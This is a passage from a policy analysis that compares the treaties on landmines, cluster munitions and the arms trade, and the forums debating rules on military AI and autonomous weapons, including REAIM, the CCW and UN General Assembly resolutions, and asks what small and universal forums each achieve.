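- **February 1997:** 111 governments discuss the Austrian draft in Vienna.
- **April 1997:** 121 countries meet near Bonn to discuss verification.
- **June 1997:** In Brussels, 97 of the 156 states present sign a declaration on what the treaty must contain.
- **September 1997:** States negotiate and adopt the final text in Oslo.
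- **December 1997:** 122 countries sign it in Ottawa.

The rules for Oslo made the deadline realistic. If consensus failed, delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority. Only states that had supported the Brussels Declaration could vote, and everyone else attended as an observer. A government therefore had to accept the aim of a complete ban before it could help decide the details. If only the 97 original signatories had voted, 33 of them would have had to oppose a proposal to block it.

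The United States tested these rules by asking for an exception for Korea, where mines helped defend the South, and another for anti-personnel mines packed with other munitions. It also wanted more time to comply. In the CCW, it could have blocked the text until it got these concessions. In Oslo, the other delegations discussed the Korean exception at length but refused it, and the United States did not sign.

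Parties to the Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they cannot attach reservations, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The core group stayed in the CCW, whose weaker protocol on mines still applies to China, Russia and the United States.

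### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. After Israel fired large numbers of them into Lebanon in the summer of 2006, about 25 states asked the CCW's review conference that November to open negotiations on a treaty. The parties agreed only to more discussion, and Norway announced that it would start its own talks.

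In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at a conference in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania declined. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and states had to endorse a declaration issued in Wellington to take full part in the final talks. In May 2008, 107 states negotiated the text in Dublin. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no delegation could count on blocking the text alone, although the states never needed to vote.

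Some supporters of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had a good deal to give up. The United Kingdom had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and hoped to keep some types, until its prime minister, Gordon Brown, dropped that demand in the last week of the talks. American allies obtained a clause that lets them fight alongside states outside the treaty. Ninety-four states signed in Oslo in December 2008, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

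Negotiators also left some advanced weapons out of the definition. A shell that releases fewer than ten small bombs is legal if each bomb is heavy enough, can detect and engage a single target, and will destroy or disable itself if it fails to explode. Delegates in Dublin counted a munition's ability to find its own target in its favour because it made stray explosions less likely. Supporters of military AI make a similar argument about precision today.

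The CCW's parties kept negotiating over cluster munitions after the Convention on Cluster Munitions entered into force. In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. About 50 states opposed it because it would have given legal cover to newer ones. The talks ended without a protocol, so in this case the consensus rule helped the supporters of a strict ban.

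### Stockpiles, production and use

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 122 states, December 1997 | 94 states, December 2008 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Weapons destroyed by parties | More than 55 million | 1.49 million, containing 179 million small bombs |
| States that still make them or may do so | 12 | 18 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

Both treaties worked best at getting members to destroy their own stocks. Ninety-four states have destroyed all their stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign that pressed for the ban. The cluster treaty has done even better, since none of its parties has declared stocks left to destroy, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Mines Action Canada (2026) also reports no confirmed case of a party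 using, making or transferring cluster munitions since it joined.

Compliance with the mine treaty is less complete. Greece and Ukraine still had stockpiled mines more than a decade after their deadlines for destroying them, and Landmine Monitor found growing signs that Ukraine was using mines. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow party to the treaty, of laying new mines on their border, which Cambodia denied.

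The effect on countries outside the treaties is harder to judge. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but 12 remain on the campaign's list of producers, and only four of those, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appeared to be actively producing or developing them in 2025. The record is worse for cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada names nine countries with evidence of new production, and Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine have used the weapons recently.

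Casualties have also risen. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, partly because of new use, production and acquisition of mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But half of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the mine ban treaty, according to figures in Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The 946 people killed or injured in cluster munition attacks that year were all in Myanmar and Ukraine, which are outside the cluster munitions treaty.

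These figures fit the view that the bans protect people where governments accept them, but they do not prove it, because governments that expect to need a weapon are less likely to sign. The British case is stronger evidence, because Britain gave up cluster munitions soon after using them in a war.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. These were the first withdrawals in its history (Hermon and Siekierski, 2026, *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty*). Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. All five countries border Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. They argued that they could not rule out using a weapon that a possible attacker relies on.

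A party at war can't complete a withdrawal from the treaty until the war ends, so in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. OpenCanada calls the announcement an apparent attempt to get around the withdrawal rule, and adds that widespread sympathy for Ukraine made it difficult for other parties to respond.

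The withdrawals support Japan's argument that rules on weapons need the relevant military powers to take part. In peacetime, a state can easily accept a ban that does not bind its neighbour, but the ban becomes much harder to keep once that neighbour invades another country. Finland and Poland withdrew from such a ban on mines, so they would probably hesitate to accept one on autonomous weapons while Russia develops them.

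Still, the five were only 3% of the membership. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined. Lebanon did so even though its own borders are insecure.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and a vote after failed consensus

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. A government must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must also assess other risks before approving a sale.

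Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty kept the negotiations within the UN. In 2009 the United States agreed to back negotiations on condition that they ran by consensus. The first conference, in July 2012, failed when the United States asked for more time and Russia and others followed. At a second conference in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the final text. The supporters took that text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3. Twenty-three states abstained, including China, India and Russia.

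The supporters had prepared for failure, and they could do this because the Assembly had convened the conference and kept the subject on its own agenda. But by then delegates had spent months adjusting the text to satisfy the large exporters, and the United States voted for it. The vote overrode three states that few others wanted to defend, whereas a vote on an autonomous weapons treaty would probably have to override both Russia and the United States.

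After the treaty was adopted, each state still had to decide whether to join, and more than 110 have. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, while the United States signed in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia has not joined. A government's position at adoption is therefore a poor predictor of its position a few years later.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

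In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States, which had asked for the operation, found no legal ground to keep the cargo, so it let the ship go. The following May, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten other countries to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and related materials.

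The Proliferation Security Initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Participants endorse a short statement of principles, agreed in September 2003, under which they search suspicious ships and aircraft as far as existing law allows. They share intelligence and practise interceptions together. The United States also signed agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered, to speed up permission to board. More than 100 states, including Russia, have endorsed the principles, but China and India have not.

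An informal coalition could not make smuggling a crime in countries that did not want to cooperate. The UN Security Council partly filled this gap in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also calls on states to cooperate against trafficking. At China's insistence, its drafters left out an explicit reference to intercepting ships, so it gave the coalition no new right to board them.

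The coalition practised stopping cargoes, and the Council complemented this work by creating legal duties for countries that had never been asked to join the coalition. The coalition's record is hard to measure because governments keep successful interceptions secret. American officials credited it with seizing centrifuge parts on their way to Libya in October 2003, but others involved said the operation had begun separately.

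This is a doubtful model for military AI. The participants were mainly restricting other people's weapons, so they gave up little, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had an interest in keeping nuclear materials from terrorists. Rules on military AI would restrict the permanent members' own forces, and each of them could veto a resolution. Navies also cannot intercept software sent over the internet. The precedent would fit better for keeping autonomous weapons away from armed groups, since the major powers might all support that.

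### The Montreux Document

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, private companies guarded convoys, bases and diplomats, and it was often unclear who was responsible when their staff killed civilians. Switzerland and the ICRC brought governments together in 2006 to work out which law applied. In September 2008, 17 states approved the resulting document in Montreux, Switzerland.

The Montreux Document, which covers private military and security companies, is not a treaty. Its first part sets out the existing obligations of the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. The second part lists more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record and requiring training before awarding a contract. Because the document creates no new duties, governments could accept it without conceding anything.

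The identity of the first 17 states mattered more than their number. They included China; the United States, the largest employer of such companies; and Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of the companies worked. About 60 states now support the document, along with the European Union, NATO and the OSCE, a European security organisation. Companies agreed their own code of conduct in 2010 and later joined governments and campaigners in an association that monitors them. Some governments hire only members, which gives companies a commercial reason to join.

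Russia never endorsed the document, and the Russian company Wagner went on to fight in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. A voluntary text influences companies that want respectable customers but has little effect on those whose main customer is indifferent to it.

Of these cases, the Montreux Document is closest to the kind of work the CCW's parties have found easiest to agree on, which is explaining how existing law applies to a new practice. A similar text on targeting software could set out what a government must check when it buys a system, supplies one to an ally or lets an ally operate one from its territory. Its first supporters would need to include the main users of such software. In 2008 the United States wanted clearer standards after its contractors had embarrassed it. The current American administration is removing requirements on military AI, so it has less reason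 to take part.

### A mine and a piece of software

Sceptics of the comparison with mines argue that inspectors can count and photograph mines, and that an army that has destroyed its stock must buy or build new ones before it can use them again. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve each attack, and an update could remove that requirement overnight. An army could also delete the software that lets drones attack without approval while inspectors watch, but keep a copy.

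This difference is smaller than it looks, because the mine treaty also depends on how a weapon works. The Claymore, for example, sprays steel balls in one direction. A soldier may lawfully fire it by hand, but a party to the treaty may not attach a tripwire so that a victim sets it off, even though the mine itself looks the same in both cases. Negotiators in 1997 distinguished between a weapon that a person fires and the same weapon left to react to whoever approaches, which is very close to the distinction that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want.

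The mine treaty's supporters also did not wait for perfect verification. Maslen and Herby recall that at the Vienna meeting in 1997, the ICRC favoured independent investigations but urged governments not to let monitoring hold up the ban. It pointed out that states had largely respected earlier bans that had no inspections. That reasoning is weaker for software, because mines leave craters, fragments and wounds that investigators can recognise, while the wreckage from a drone strike may not reveal whether a person or a program chose the target.

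AI also has far more uses than a mine. Software that recognises a person in a video can guide a rescue team as well as a weapon, so no government would destroy it as it destroyed its mines. This is a strong argument against a treaty banning military AI in general, but hardly any state has asked for one. The ICRC proposes two narrower bans, which would allow an army to keep the recognition software for other work.

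The military value of autonomy is the harder problem for a treaty. In 1996, 15 retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a mine ban would be militarily responsible. Armies had other ways to slow infantry. Autonomy, by contrast, helps soldiers overcome the jamming they face now, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that recognises its target can finish the attack without that link. Armies in Ukraine have also avoided jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, but a cable can snag or break and limits the drone's range.

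The mine ban came after the Cold War, when few European governments expected to defend a long front. By contrast, governments are now debating autonomous weapons during a large war in which both sides are racing to improve them.

### Stigma and money

Supporters of the mine and cluster bans reply that these treaties changed the behaviour of governments that never signed. The United States followed much of the mine ban without signing it. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and rarely used them after the Gulf War of 1991. According to Global Rift, the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided these mines for years because the treaty had made using them shameful.

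Financial restrictions added to the pressure on weapons makers, especially those producing cluster munitions. Belgium banned investment in these producers in 2007, and other countries and many banks followed. Singapore's ST Engineering stopped making cluster munitions in 2015. The American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop too, citing weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Neither Singapore nor the United States had signed the treaty, but their companies wanted investors and customers in countries that had.

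Some of these gains have since disappeared. In late 2024 the United States twice announced transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing its 1992 policy. Israel's last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them by 2020, but Israel has resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon, Mines Action Canada reports. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty, joined only by Russia.

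Stigma may also get too much credit for the limited use of mines in the two decades after 1997. The major powers mostly fought short air campaigns or wars against insurgents in those years, and fixed minefields were of limited use in either. Russia used mines on a large scale once it was fighting along a front of more than a thousand kilometres. Stigma probably kept some governments from using a weapon they could do without, but there is much less evidence that it restrained any government that badly wanted to use it.

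Companies that make military AI might be more exposed to public opinion than the makers of mines were, because many also sell to consumers, hospitals and foreign governments. A treaty could give them a reason to build versions that its members can lawfully buy. But military customers can also push companies in the opposite direction, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and a company that turns down military work can lose a very large customer to a less scrupulous competitor.

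Stigmatising a weapon is also easier when people can see what caused the harm. Campaigners against landmines could show a child who had lost a leg without needing an expert to explain the cause. The victim of an autonomous weapon may look no different from the victim of a piloted drone. Campaigners might therefore find it easier to turn opinion against weapons designed to find and attack people than against unpredictable software.

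### Whether a treaty needs the major powers

In Vienna in 1997, the ICRC told governments that no major treaty in humanitarian law had attracted every state at the outset. Some states took decades to join the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and the United States joined only in 1975. Two of the major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand in the body. The vast majority of states nevertheless observed both rules.

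Those examples show that a treaty can start without important states and still shape what armies consider normal. They are less useful as a guide to restraining a state that stays outside the treaty, because armies did not find gas or expanding bullets decisive, and fear of retaliation helped prevent the use of gas in the Second World War.

How the absence of the missing powers matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If the aim is to stop a government from using a weapon on its own territory or in its own wars, only that government has to join. Croatia's farmers are safer because Croatia has cleared its mines, whatever the United States does. If the aim is to reassure a country about its neighbour, a treaty without the neighbour may even leave the country feeling less safe. Autonomous weapons raise both concerns, but governments near Russia or China will think mainly about their neighbour.

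Campaigners count 130 states in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons, far more than supported Axworthy when he set his deadline. But these states do not yet agree on what to forbid, whereas the central demand of the Brussels Declaration of 1997 was a complete ban on using, stockpiling, making and transferring one kind of weapon, anti-personnel landmines.

The record of the cluster munitions treaty suggests that whether Russia or the United States would sign a treaty on autonomous weapons matters less than whether the countries just below them in military power would. Britain, France and Germany gave up cluster munitions when they joined the earlier treaty, and much of the pressure on foreign companies came from markets like theirs. France and Germany have also joined Brazil's statement in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons. A treaty without countries at this level would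 consist mainly of states that have no autonomous weapons to give up.

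## What small and universal forums each achieve

Governments have banned mines and cluster munitions without the largest military powers, but they have not agreed on a binding rule written for military AI. Since 2023 they have produced declarations, UN resolutions, a drafting mandate and a spoken understanding. The forums behind them range from two states to 193, so comparing them gives some idea of how a forum's size affects what it can achieve.

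### Nine texts compared

| Text | States | United States | China | Russia | Legal form | Specificity | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Political declaration | Low: general aims | Seoul summit |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 | Endorsed | Did not join | Did not join | Political declaration | Medium: ten measures | One plenary, three working groups, then suspension |
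| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Declined | Not invited | Political declaration | Medium: principles and named risks | A Coruña summit |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 to 2, 5 abstaining | For | For | Against | UN recommendation | Low: asks for views | Secretary-general's report |
| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 to 5, 5 abstaining | Against | For | Against | UN recommendation | Low: sets up a meeting | Geneva exchanges, June 2026 |
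| REAIM Pathways, February 2026 | 45 | Declined | Declined | Not invited | Political declaration | High: tasks for defence ministries | Nairobi summit, April 2027 |
| Military AI resolution, October 2026 (committee) | 171 in favour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | UN recommendation | Low: sets up talks | "Structured dialogue" |
| CCW mandate, November 2026 | 128 parties, by consensus | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Decision on procedure | Low: a drafting task | Ten meeting days a year, report in 2028 |
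| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | 2 | Announced it | Has not confirmed it | Not involved | Spoken understanding | Low: one idea in several versions | Leaders' meeting in Miami |

The specificity ratings reflect how well a defence ministry would know what to do after reading the text. For the October 2026 vote, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* gives the total in favour but not how each country voted.

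The totals measure different things. A government that endorsed the Pathways publicly accepted 28 paragraphs of advice addressed to it. A government that voted for resolution 80/58 mainly supported a three-day meeting, and a CCW party counted towards the 128 by not objecting. The Assembly's 171 votes therefore do not show almost four times as much support for limits on military AI as the 45 endorsements of the Pathways.

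No highly detailed text in the table has the support of the United States, China or Russia. The Assembly's texts have by far the most supporters, but they mainly arrange reports and meetings. Only the CCW mandate has the agreement of all three powers, and it commits them to more drafting without requiring any change to their weapons. The GGE's report of September 2026 is a partial exception, because all three also accepted its limits on targets, duration and area, but it has no legal force.

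### The smallest number that works

The best-known case for small forums is *Minilateralism* (2009) by Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*. Naím argued that talks among nearly 200 countries had produced few results since the early 1990s, and that governments should instead bring together the smallest number of countries that could make the largest difference to a problem.

This "magic number" depends on the problem. Naím put it at 21 for the spread of nuclear weapons and at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gases. He expected the countries left out to call the method undemocratic. He answered that a deal among the essential countries could later open to any state willing to accept its rules.

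The number of countries needed for an agreement on military AI depends on what it covers. Two are enough for rules on how American and Chinese drone ships behave when they meet. A promise about nuclear command would need all nine nuclear-armed states, although the United States and Russia alone would cover nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. An agreement on cheap armed drones would probably need too many participants for a small forum, since many countries and armed groups can build them from commercial parts.

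REAIM and the Political Declaration are smaller than the UN, but they do not fit Naím's model, which calls for the states whose participation matters most. Their organisers gathered the states that were willing, and every forum in the table smaller than the CCW lacks at least one of the three powers. The fall in endorsements at A Coruña is therefore a weak test of his theory.

The theory assumes that the essential countries could agree if fewer others took part. That is a weak assumption for autonomous weapons, because Russia and the United States both reject binding rules on them and would presumably still do so in a meeting of three. A smaller forum has fewer positions to reconcile, but it does not overcome a major power's opposition to the result.

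### What members get that others do not

Economists who study clubs ask why a state would join one. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus set out conditions for a club to succeed. Members must share something valuable, each must gain more than it pays in dues, and no member should want to leave. The club must also be able to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply. As a penalty, he proposed that countries with a common carbon price put a tariff on imports from countries without one.

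AUKUS meets these conditions fairly well. Its members can buy one another's undersea payloads and trade most military technology without individual permits. A company outside the three countries lacks that access.

REAIM offers endorsing states very little that other states can't get. Any defence ministry can download the Pathways and copy its advice on testing, whether or not its government endorsed the text. The Political Declaration was only slightly more exclusive, since countries that had not endorsed it could still attend its plenary. This openness helps spread good practice, but it also means a government loses almost nothing by staying out. That may help explain why 24 states on the first REAIM summit's list were missing from the list at the summit in Spain.

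A shared benefit is particularly important when restraint means giving something up. Ariga describes states as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each fears that accepting limits will put it behind its rivals. Suppose two rival armies must each decide whether to restrict autonomous weapons. Each gets 3 points if both restrict them and 2 if neither does. If only one restricts them, it gets 1 point and the other gets 4.

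Each army gains a point by refusing restrictions, whatever its rival does. Both therefore refuse and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had accepted. An agreement between them would help only if an army that broke it would lose more than the one point it gained, for instance because the rival would notice and respond. Endorsement by 45 other states does not change any of these numbers.

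Many of the REAIM texts' recommendations do not involve this dilemma. An air force that tests its drone-recognition software properly is better off even if its rival does no testing. A coalition without the major powers can therefore do useful work on testing, training and procurement, but it has much less to offer an army worried about giving up an advantage.

### Speed

Small forums are expected to work faster than universal ones, and two of them did. The United States recruited 45 other governments for the Political Declaration within nine months of announcing the first draft, and REAIM produced three texts in three years.

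The UN General Assembly's First Committee, with 193 members, has approved a text on military AI every autumn since 2024. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 and has moved more slowly, even though it has fewer members. Its size matters less than the fact that a single government can stop a decision there. No single government could do that in the mine ban talks, and 122 countries signed a treaty 14 months after Canada proposed it.

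Two-state talks, like larger consensus bodies, can be slow because nothing happens unless every party agrees. The American and Chinese memorandum on military crisis communication, for example, was still unfinished in September 2026.

The comparison somewhat overstates the Assembly's advantage, because ordering a meeting is easier than writing a rule. After the Assembly decided to negotiate an arms trade treaty, governments took more than three years to reach the 2013 vote that adopted it. That was still quicker than the CCW's work on autonomous weapons, which has not produced a treaty.

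### Detail and depth

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, a detailed text can be shallow. The Political Declaration's ten measures largely described existing American policy, so the United States had to change little. They would have been deep for Malawi, which also endorsed the declaration, if it had to build a system of testing and legal review from scratch.

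Many theorists expect agreements with more members to be shallower, because a large group has to write a text that its least willing member can accept. The last night of the CCW's review conference fits this expectation well, since the parties removed the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" to satisfy very few objectors.

The REAIM figures are weaker evidence that detail reduces support. Each text was more specific than the last, but the number of endorsers rose from 57 to 61 for the Blueprint before falling to 45 for the next text. If detail alone had driven governments away, the Blueprint should have lost support too.

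Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments arises mainly when every member must adopt the same policy. If members can promise different amounts, a cautious state can join without weakening what an ambitious one has promised. The CCW seeks one text for all its parties, so it faces the full trade-off. In REAIM, a reluctant government can decline the text without preventing others from endorsing it, but it cannot accept only part of it.

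Although few governments endorsed the Pathways at A Coruña, the document could still achieve more than the Blueprint if 45 governments carried it out and the 61 that endorsed the Blueprint changed nothing. The endorsements do not show how many governments are carrying out the Pathways.

### Having a say

The Assembly's clearest advantage is that every government can speak, propose amendments and vote. Vincent Pouliot, a political scientist whom Natorski cites, distinguishes multilateral diplomacy from minilateral groups and coalitions by its inclusive, regular and principled dialogue. By that standard, the Shenzhen talks are the least legitimate forum in the table for everyone but the two participants. This is a minor problem when they discuss their own hotline, but a serious one if they set terms that other armies must accept.

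REAIM falls between the two. Its regional consultations reached far beyond its list of endorsers, but the host still decided whom to invite. Russia resented this, and Javadi and Onderco report that Iran complained about its exclusion from the first summit. They preferred REAIM to the American declaration, but thought the UN should eventually take responsibility for military AI because it is a truly global forum based on international law.

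A universal forum can approve a text that many states oppose. In November 2026, less than a month after 171 states supported the Dutch and South Korean draft, another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The draft called for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, which European governments usually support. EconoTimes reported that the United States and the European Union still objected to it.

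The gap in votes partly reflected differences in the two drafts' subject and wording, but the sponsors must have mattered too. A good sponsor brings some trust to a universal forum that the voting rules can't provide. The Netherlands and South Korea had spent years consulting governments in several regions before the 2026 vote, while Russia's partners were a small group with poor relations with the West.

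Legitimacy also depends on whether a forum's members know the subject. Many delegates at the UN are diplomats with little experience of buying or testing military software. Horowitz and Kahn worry that talks on binding rules could stop reflecting what armies are doing. Defence officials in a small group know more about military practice, but they have an interest in rules that suit their own programmes.

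### Keeping the promises

None of the nine texts provides for inspections, so the table shows little about compliance. Even a perfect compliance record might be misleading. Downs and his co-authors warned that states often keep agreements because the agreements require so little.

The United States could easily keep to the Political Declaration as long as the declaration's measures matched Pentagon practice. When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to remove what it called "blockers" in testing, the other endorsers had no procedure under the declaration for asking whether this was consistent with what the United States had promised. A universal text with the same terms would have had the same weakness.

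Some standards set by small coalitions largely enforce themselves. If an Australian company builds an undersea payload with the wrong connector, the British navy can't install it and the company loses a sale, so no inspector is needed to find the fault. Rules on restraint lack this check because a state may gain by breaking them secretly. For example, a state might make its drones wait for human approval during an exercise, then let them attack without it in a war to gain a military advantage.

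A forum's size matters less here than what its members have promised. AUKUS can enforce a common connector without a treaty, but its three members would struggle to prove to an outsider that their software never selects a human target.

### Overlap without a hierarchy

A regime complex is a set of institutions that cover overlapping parts of one subject, with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources. Creutz and colleagues apply it to AI governance as a whole. It also fits military AI, where the CCW can't overrule a REAIM text, and the Assembly can urge the CCW's parties to negotiate but can't order them to.

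Robert Keohane and Victor developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that such arrangements appear when governments want different things, are unsure what the rules will cost and see little gain in linking every part of a problem. They thought these arrangements had an advantage over a single comprehensive treaty because governments can set different rules and membership for different parts of the problem, and can adapt one part without reopening the rest.

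Military AI has benefited from having several forums. The CCW's remit excludes software that only recommends a target, so REAIM and the Assembly took up the subject without changing that remit. When the United States suspended work on the Political Declaration, REAIM still offered some of the same advice on testing and training. If all this work had taken place in one American-led forum, much more of it would have stopped.

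Keohane and Victor thought that only some regime complexes work well, and they proposed six criteria for judging them: coherence, accountability, determinacy (how clear the rules are), sustainability, fairness and the quality of their knowledge. The regime complex for military AI does reasonably well on sustainability, since several forums have survived the loss of American support. It does badly on determinacy. The GGE's report covers autonomous weapons, the Pathways cover military AI in general, and the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An army using all three kinds of system has no authoritative way to know which text its neighbours expect it to follow.

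### Shopping for a forum

When forums overlap, governments can choose the one most likely to give them what they want. Marc Busch's *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007) examines this choice in trade disputes. Besides trying to win the case, a country may consider which forum will set a precedent that it can use later, or that others might use against it.

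A trade dispute illustrates the choice between forums. In 1996 the United States challenged Canada's restrictions on certain American magazines at the World Trade Organization, although both countries also belonged to the North American Free Trade Agreement. The North American agreement exempted cultural industries. The world trade rules had no equivalent exemption, and the United States won the case.

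Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that the freedom to choose between forums mainly helps powerful states. These states can move a subject to a new forum when weaker states start to organise in the old one, and can use narrow, one-off agreements to keep weaker states from trading support across issues. Daniel Drezner added in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that only large governments can afford enough lawyers and diplomats to follow every forum.

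American policy since 2025 fits much of this argument. The United States rejects UN work that might lead to rules on military AI, but discusses the same technology with China in private talks, where the other 191 UN members can't propose amendments. Russia's preferences also fit. It wants detailed work done in the CCW and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission for everything else, both of which require consensus.

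Weaker states also seek out forums that favor them. Laurence Helfer showed in *Regime Shifting* (2004) how developing countries took disputes over patents from the World Trade Organization to UN bodies on health, biodiversity and human rights, where they expected more favorable treatment. Austria similarly took the issue of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly. At the Belén conference, Latin American and Caribbean governments, some of them outside the CCW, agreed on a stronger demand than the CCW would have accepted.

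It is usually easier for a state to find a forum where it can block a rule than one where it can impose a rule. Russia can stop a negotiation in the CCW unless the other states leave. Austria can use the General Assembly to start a discussion that Russia dislikes, but it can't make Russia accept the result.

### Same forum, different government

The table has a serious weakness as a test of forum design because American policy changed during the period it covers. The United States voted for resolution 79/239 in December 2024 and against resolution 80/58 a year later. The Assembly had the same voting rules and nearly the same members both times, and the Netherlands and South Korea led both texts. Only North Korea and Russia opposed the draft in the 2024 committee vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.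 By the following autumn, Donald Trump had returned to office and the United States had joined those two countries in voting against.

American support fell in small forums as well. The United States backed all four texts in the table that predate Trump's return, but has since declined the Pathways and suspended work on the Political Declaration. Its votes on other subjects changed too. In October 2026, it alone opposed a resolution from Japan, Colombia and South Africa on the illicit trade in small arms. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* links the American votes of 2025 to Trump's re-election.

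Much of the fall in support between the Seoul and A Coruña summits may have come from events in Washington, which also made some American allies more cautious. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that middle-power summits had stopped working.

The change of government explains why the United States pulled back from some forums, and decision rules help explain which ones. The United States kept taking part in the CCW, where it can block a decision, and in talks with China, where nothing passes without its agreement. It turned against forums where others could adopt a text without it. A veto does not guarantee American cooperation, as the Disarmament Commission found in 2026, but it seems to make participation easier to accept.

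China is a better test of the forum's effect because it has had the same leader throughout. It endorsed the first REAIM text but declined the next two, never joined the Political Declaration, and voted for both Assembly resolutions in the table. China seems more comfortable supporting texts on military AI at the UN than endorsing ones that the United States or its partners draft elsewhere.

The wording may have mattered as much as the forum, since the Blueprint contained a sentence on nuclear weapons that China disliked. Similarly, France and the United Kingdom opposed the Assembly's text on AI in nuclear command but not its broader text on military AI, although the United Nations recorded both votes on the same day.

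Nine texts and one large change in American policy are not enough evidence to separate these causes precisely. Forum size probably explains less than it first appears to. If a later American administration returned to REAIM but still opposed the Assembly's dialogue, that would be much better evidence that the forum itself matters.

### Useful variety or splintering

In early 2024, when the United States and China had both endorsed the Hague text, Creutz and colleagues called the spread of different approaches "pragmatic yet promising". They expected coalitions to form around competing ideas for governing military AI, even if some of these clashed. The coalition whose ideas attracted the most support from others would then dominate. No coalition has become dominant since.

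Horowitz and Kahn defend having a variety of forums on more practical grounds. Diplomats at the UN tend to focus on restrictions, while armed forces want to know how to use AI safely and effectively. REAIM brings the two groups together, which neither a treaty negotiation nor an internal Pentagon programme does very well.

Ariga sees the same division and is much less hopeful. The governments racing to deploy AI measure success by speed and adoption, and work mostly inside their own defence ministries. Those that want safeguards measure success by compliance and accountability, and meet in multilateral forums. Because the two groups use different terms and timetables, they fail to address each other's concerns. Ariga warns that the resulting rules could arrive after armies have adopted the technology, and could do little to prevent harm from it.

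Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, questions whether agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful states openly sideline them. If those states refuse common limits, the rules may reflect their power more than any shared principle. This is hard to dispute for autonomous weapons, because the existing texts, even taken together, do not oblige the United States, China or Russia to give up any system it wants.

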